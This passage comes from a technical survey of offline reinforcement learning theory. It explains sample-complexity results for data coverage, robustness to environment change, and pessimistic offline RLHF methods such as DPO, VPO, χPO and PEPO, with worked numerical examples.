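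The agents need only about H rounds of communication, up to logarithmic factors, if the interval between rounds grows by a factor of 1 + 2/H each time. Early rounds must be frequent because the local estimates change quickly at first and would otherwise diverge from one another. The bound is H³ times the minimum for an algorithm with access to all the records in one place. The theorem gives no formal privacy guarantee, and visit counts for rare conditions could still reveal something about individual patients.

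### Adding some new data

If a dataset doesn't include the right action, the learner has to collect new data to try it. In *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023) ask how much new data is needed when an existing dataset covers most of the optimal policy's path but not all of it. They define C*(σ) as the coverage ratio after leaving out the worst-covered pairs, which can account for at most a fraction σ of the optimal policy's visits. In the three-pair example from the first section, C*(0) is 5. C*(0.1) is 1.5 because it leaves out the third pair, which makes up 10% of the optimal policy's visits. If the third pair were missing from the data, C*(0) would be infinite but C*(0.1) would still be 1.5.

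Their algorithm has three stages. The learner first runs some episodes to estimate how often any given policy would visit each state-action pair, and uses half of the old dataset to estimate what that dataset covers. Next, the learner collects new episodes with two policies, one that imitates the old data and one that explores the rest of the environment. Finally, it runs a pessimistic model-based algorithm on the new episodes and the other half of the old data. Only this last stage needs the rewards.

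For small enough ε, the algorithm succeeds if, up to constants and logarithms,

- the old and new episodes together number at least H³SC*(σ)/ε², and
- the new episodes number at least H³SA·min{Hσ, 1}/ε².

These conditions are stated in whole episodes. The user doesn't need to choose σ, because the guarantee holds for whichever value gives the best result. With the numbers from the table, pure exploration takes 10¹¹ episodes. If the old data miss 0.1% of the optimal policy's visits and C*(0.001) is 2, 10⁹ new episodes are enough. But if the missing share reaches 1/H, here 10%, the second condition is the same as for pure exploration.

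Mixing offline learning with exploration helps when the gap in the data's coverage is small. Xie and colleagues found that it gains little in the worst case, but their analysis described the data by C* alone. C* is infinite whether the data miss one rare state-action pair or nearly all of them, while C*(σ) distinguishes these cases.

The guarantee also requires a very long burn-in. The algorithm treats a pair as covered only if its frequency in the old data exceeds a threshold, and one term in that threshold is H⁴S⁴A⁴/N, where N is the number of preparatory episodes for each step. In the example, N would have to be around 10²⁸ before any pair could pass. The theorem therefore establishes the hundredfold saving only for extremely small errors, not for an error of 0.1.

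### When the environment has changed

Pooling and exploration both provide more information about the environment that produced the data. A policy can also fail because the environment has changed by the time someone uses it, for instance because a hospital's patients have become older. Better coverage would not solve this problem, because even a dataset with many examples of every treatment in every condition could still describe the earlier, younger patients.

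Shi and Chi address this by looking for the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of possible environments. The set contains every environment whose transition probabilities, for each state, action and step, are within a distance R of those in the environment that produced the data. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their algorithm, DRVI-LCB, works like VI-LCB but replaces the average value of the next state with the lowest average that any environment in the set allows, before subtracting a penalty for scarce data. More data shrinks the penalty but does not remove the allowance for a changed environment.

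The penalty has to be larger than in VI-LCB when some transitions are rare. The worst environment in the set may make a rare bad outcome much more common, so an error in estimating its probability matters more. For small enough ε, the required number of records is about

S·C*_rob·H⁵ / (P_min·R²·ε²)

where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability along the optimal robust policy's path. C*_rob is the clipped coverage ratio in the worst environment in the set. It is finite only if the data cover the states and actions that the robust policy would reach in all of these environments. Guarding against change therefore usually requires better coverage, and it cannot make up for missing data.

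Shi and Chi prove that for a radius R below about 1/(20H), every algorithm needs at least H⁴SC*_rob/ε² records, so a little robustness does not make learning easier. When R is close to log(1/P_min), their upper bound is within a factor of H² of the minimum number of records. Such a radius is large. If P_min is 1/10,000, the result applies to R between about 3.2 and 4.2, and a radius of 3.2 already lets an outcome with a 4% chance become certain. As R approaches zero, the upper bound grows without limit even though the problem becomes the ordinary, non-robust one, so the bound is loose for very small R.

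The user must choose R but cannot tell from old records how much the environment will change. No choice of R protects against a complication that was previously impossible, because the KL divergence is infinite if the new environment allows a transition that had zero probability in the old one. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) uses total variation distance instead and replaces the table with a linear model in d features. Its bound improves on earlier ones by a factor of at least d, up to logarithmic factors.

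## What do the results imply for training language models on fixed preference data?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In offline RLHF, the judgements form a fixed dataset of comparisons, each with a prompt x, an answer y₊ that somebody preferred and an answer y₋ that they rejected. The model is the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.

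The theorems of Li and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues do not cover this problem. Chi took it up two years later with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon and Google in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), where they look for a form of pessimism that works for large neural networks.

### From comparisons to a policy

A comparison shows which answer somebody preferred, but not how good either answer is. The Bradley–Terry model fills this gap by giving each answer a reward r(x, y) and assuming that

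P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely, which means minimizing

ℓ(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

They then look for the policy that maximizes

J(r, π) = average reward − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

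Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The second term, called KL regularisation, discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model, and β sets its strength. For a given reward function, the best policy is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies an answer's odds against another by about 148.

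Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two stages. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Z(x) term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Substituting into ℓ(r) leaves a loss that contains only the policy, and developers can train the language model on it directly:

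−Σ log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)])

### What carries over from the tabular results

Cen and colleagues describe text generation as a Markov decision process in one section of their paper. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the old text with the token appended. The transitions are therefore known and deterministic, while the reward must be inferred from comparisons. The tabular papers instead assume known rewards and unknown transitions. Their leave-one-out argument and variance-based penalties deal with errors in estimated transitions, which don't arise when the transitions are already known.

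Counting how often each state appears in the data is also infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nearly every count would be zero and a bound proportional to the number of states would be useless.

The lesson about maximizing noisy estimates does carry over, although this is an inference from the tabular theorems, which don't prove it. Comparisons give little information about answers unlike those in the dataset. A learned reward function will overrate some of these answers, and training then makes them more likely, much as the naive rule chose the treatment with a single lucky trial. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe this as overoptimization, in which the answers get worse while their score under the learned reward keeps rising. New comparisons reduce the problem but are expensive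 to collect.

The idea that data need only cover one good policy has counterparts for preference data, but these require separate proofs. Cen and colleagues cite the pessimistic Q-learning paper as evidence that confidence bounds work in tabular problems. They say such bounds are extremely difficult to construct for neural networks, so their method doesn't use them.

### Penalizing reward functions that promise too much

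Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) applies its penalty to whole reward functions instead of to individual actions. Let J*(r) be the highest value of J(r, π) over all policies, which is the value that a developer would expect after trusting r completely. Offline VPO chooses the reward function that minimizes

ℓ(r) + α·J*(r)

and then finds the best policy for it. If two reward functions explain the comparisons equally well, VPO prefers the one that promises less. (The online form reverses the sign of the penalty, so that the model explores answers that might turn out to be good.)

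One difficulty is that adding 10 to every reward leaves all the comparisons unchanged but raises J*(r) by 10. Cen and colleagues therefore fix the level by requiring the average reward to be zero under some chosen distribution of answers, π_cal. This also makes J*(r) easy to compute. By the equation for the reward above, r(x, y) − β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] has the same value for every answer to a prompt. Its average over answers from π_r is J*(r), so its average over answers from π_cal must be J*(r) too. The reward averages zero there, which leaves

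J*(r) = −β × the average of log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over answers from π_cal

The VPO loss is therefore the DPO loss minus αβ times the average of log π(y | x) over answers from π_cal. The extra term trains the model to keep producing those answers. If π_cal is the reference model, this term penalizes KL(π_ref ‖ π), the same divergence as before with the two models swapped. If π_cal consists of the preferred answers in the dataset, the loss resembles DPO-Positive, an existing variant of DPO developed for practical reasons.

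For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the dataset compares only A with B. If A wins 73% of the time and β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when A is 2.7 times as probable as B, whatever the probability of C. Probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10% fit perfectly, and so do 7%, 3% and 90%. With π_cal set to the reference model, VPO keeps C at 10% for any positive α. The drawback of this caution is that VPO also pulls the probabilities of A and B somewhat closer together than the data imply.

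The link to pessimism comes from swapping the order of two optimisations. Since J*(r) is a maximum over policies, VPO minimizes over reward functions the maximum over policies of ℓ(r) + αJ(r, π). This expression is convex in r and concave in π, so the learned policy also solves

max over π of min over r of { J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α }

VPO scores each policy by its value under the least favourable reward function, with an added term that rules out functions that fit the comparisons badly. It then picks the policy with the highest score, as the LCB rule does with actions. A larger α allows reward functions that fit the comparisons less well and makes the method more cautious.

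### What the theorem guarantees

Cen and colleagues prove their guarantee for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. Let B be an upper limit on the length of the vector of weights. With N comparisons and α = √N, the loss is at most of order

[(e^B·(√d + κ) + B)·m + e^B·κ² + Bκ + 1] / √N

leaving out a logarithmic term. The quantity m describes how well the comparisons cover the optimal policy's average features, so it plays the part that C* plays in the tabular theory. The quantity κ measures the gap between the average features of the learned policy and those of π_cal. The gap counts for more in directions where the compared answers seldom differ.

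κ makes this weaker than a single-policy guarantee. If the compared answers never differ in some feature, but the learned policy and π_cal differ in it, κ grows like √N and the bound increases as data accumulate. In the tabular theory, pessimism removed this dependence on what the learned policy does. Cen and colleagues state the 1/√N rate for datasets with "sufficient coverage", and describe m only as "reminiscent of" the single-policy coefficient.

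The required number of comparisons also grows with the square of e^B. With B = 5, e^B is about 148 and its square is about 22,000. The growth is this fast because large reward gaps are hard to measure from comparisons. An answer that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8%, so it takes many comparisons to tell these cases apart. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

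### The ARC-Challenge test

Cen and colleagues tested VPO offline on language models using ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired the correct answer to each training question with each of three wrong ones. They then trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Flan-T5-XL with VPO, DPO and IPO, another offline method, tuning each method on a validation set. On 1,172 test questions, VPO was the most accurate method for all three models. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 iterations and kept falling with longer training, while VPO's held steady.

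One would expect this pattern if VPO prevents overoptimization, but the test departs from the theorem's assumption of bounded rewards. The correct answer is preferred in every comparison, so a larger reward gap always fits the data better, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Training DPO on such data also keeps pushing its probabilities toward extremes, which may make its decline larger than it would be with noisy human preferences. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and the result may not hold for current ones.

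### Is KL regularisation cautious enough?

Ordinary RLHF uses a KL penalty to discourage departures from the reference model, but Huang and colleagues argue that this penalty is not pessimistic enough because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 50%. This answer adds 0.5 × log 5,000, or about 4.3, to the KL divergence. It adds 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500, to the average probability ratio π/π_ref under the new policy, which is the χ²-divergence up to a constant and a factor of 2.

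Huang and colleagues also show that the χ²-divergence bounds how much a reward function's error can grow under a new policy. The function's average error on the new policy's answers is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its typical error on the reference model's answers. Penalizing χ² therefore penalizes a policy for relying on rewards that the data don't support.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z standing for π/π_ref, χPO uses z + log z. With the best choice of β, its loss is at most of order

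V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, R is the range of true rewards, V is a limit on the differences between the rewards the policies imply, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C is the average of π/π_ref under the policy one wants to match. The bound depends only on that policy's coverage, so it is a single-policy guarantee for preference data. The best β depends on C, which one generally cannot determine from the data. Choosing β without using C worsens the bound's dependence from √C to C.

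Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four answers. The reference model gives answer 0 half the time, answers 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and answer 3 the rest of the time. Answer 0 has a reward of 1/2, either answer 1 or answer 2 has a reward of 1, and the other two have a reward of 0. In about 14% of large datasets, neither answer 1 nor answer 2 appears, and the learner may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. If it wrongly assigns that reward to answer 2, then with n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives answer 2 a probability of 69% and cuts answer 0 from 50% to 31%. At the same β, χPO gives answer 2 about 0.05% and answer 0 nearly all the rest. Raising β to 0.1 would solve DPO's problem here, but Huang and colleagues extend the example so that no β works well.

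Huang and colleagues also show that VPO's loss, which they call "DPO+SFT", fails on this example. The reference model gives answers 1 and 2 the same probability, so the two candidate reward functions yield the same value and the penalty can't distinguish them. VPO's theorem still holds because it covers linear rewards, where the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. That average would assign 1/2 to both answers 1 and 2 and give the learner no reason to abandon answer 0. They point out that large language models do not satisfy the convexity condition that such guarantees require.

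χPO has a restrictive assumption of its own, which is that the reference model produced the answers in the dataset. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that developers often violate it. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a DPO-style model on each. It then favours answers that all the models consider likely, by scoring each answer with the lowest of their rescaled probabilities. PEPO has a single-policy guarantee without the assumption about the data, though only in the tabular setting. Generating an answer takes longer when the models disagree.

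Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently beat DPO on Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and also performed well on the larger Yi-34B. These tests support pessimism on somewhat newer models than those in the ARC-Challenge test, but with PEPO rather than VPO.

### Faster rates for a different target

Several papers from 2026 have more favourable results for KL regularisation. They prove that the error shrinks like 1/n, much faster than 1/√n, and some do so without pessimism.

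*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies single decisions with S contexts, A actions and numerical rewards. Its method subtracts a count-based penalty from each average reward, then applies the formula for π_r. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar result for the swapped divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) extends the analysis to many steps, using the variance-based penalty and the data-splitting method of Li and colleagues.

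The results without pessimism come from games. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) consider two players who each propose an answer, and the payoff is how often people prefer one answer to the other. This allows circular preferences, which no single reward function can represent. The data must cover the equilibrium and every case where one player departs from it. Huang and colleagues had shown that single-policy coverage is not enough for such general preferences. In *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, Chen and Zhang (2026) allow m players with different goals. They require the data to cover every departure by one player from the reference policies, which users can check because they know those policies.

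The table leaves out constants and logarithms. C measures coverage as defined in each paper, K is the number of state-action pairs, and H is the effective horizon. In many of these papers, η stands for 1/β.

| Work | Pessimism | Data must cover | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Yes | Optimal regularised policy | SAC/(βn) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Optimal regularised policy | SAC²/(βn) |
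| Liu, for β ≥ 1.4H | Yes | Optimal regularised policy | KCH³/(βn) |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Departures from equilibrium | Order 1/n |
| Chen and Zhang | No | Departures from the reference | mC·e^(m/β)/(βn) |

These rates are consistent with the lower bounds of order 1/ε² for unregularised problems because they apply to a different loss, the gap in value between the best regularised policy and the learned policy, with the KL penalty included in the value. This loss equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies. An error of size e in the rewards changes the log-probabilities by about e/β. Near the optimum, the divergence grows with the square of that change, so the loss is about e²/β. Since e shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks like 1/(βn). Without regularisation, a small error can flip the choice between two actions, and the loss is proportional to e.

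A developer who cares only about reward must also account for the reward lost to regularisation. If the best unregularised policy gives no answer more than C times its reference probability, regularisation lowers the reward by at most β log C. To keep this loss below ε, β must be at most about ε/log C, and then 1/(βε) is again of order 1/ε². Ji and colleagues make the transition explicit by showing that about SAC/(ε·max{ε, β}) records are enough, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If SAC is 1,000, ε is 0.01 and β is 0.1, this is a million records, compared with ten million without regularisation.

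Liu's results also help reconcile these papers with the work of Huang and colleagues. When many actions are rare and β is below about H/log n, the method that uses its estimates unadjusted can lose a constant fraction of H, even though the data cover the optimal policy well, whereas the pessimistic method does not. In the four-answer example, DPO fails when β is below 1/(2 log n), which is the same threshold up to a constant. KL regularisation can therefore substitute for pessimism when β is large compared with the possible reward, but not when β is small.

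A large β severely restricts how much training can change a model. With deterministic transitions, as in text generation, the optimal regularised policy gives no answer more than e^(H/β) times its reference probability. At β = 1.4H, where Liu's matching bounds begin, training could therefore at most roughly double the probability of any answer. Chen and Zhang's result is no more helpful when β is small, because the factor e^(m/β) becomes very large. With two players and β = 0.1, it is about 500 million.

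### One judgement for a whole answer

Most of these analyses treat an entire answer as one decision. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) keeps the individual steps but assumes that the learner receives only one label for the whole sequence. Its algorithm, OPAC, fits rewards for each step that add up to the observed totals, and evaluates policies pessimistically. If the candidate reward and value functions are rich enough, OPAC needs about H⁴C/ε² sequences, where H is the number of steps and C is the single-policy coverage ratio. Ren and Xie prove that H⁴/ε² is unavoidable, even when the outcome of every action is known and there are only two actions. When the learner receives the reward at every step, H³ replaces H⁴.

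The same approach works if people only say which of two complete sequences they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the dependence on H, C and n stays the same, up to constants that depend on the preference model. This result is closer to offline RLHF than the tabular theorems are, because it combines many steps, comparisons and single-policy coverage. The formula still gives a large number of comparisons, 200 million before constants, for 100 steps, C = 2 and a target error of 1% of the highest possible total.

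The guarantee also depends on the goal being a sum of rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a proof, which one wrong line invalidates. For a task with H steps, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H labelled sequences, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps, even with good coverage and deterministic transitions. Ren and Xie prove polynomial bounds for other ways of combining rewards, if different rewards at the individual steps still produce noticeably different labels.
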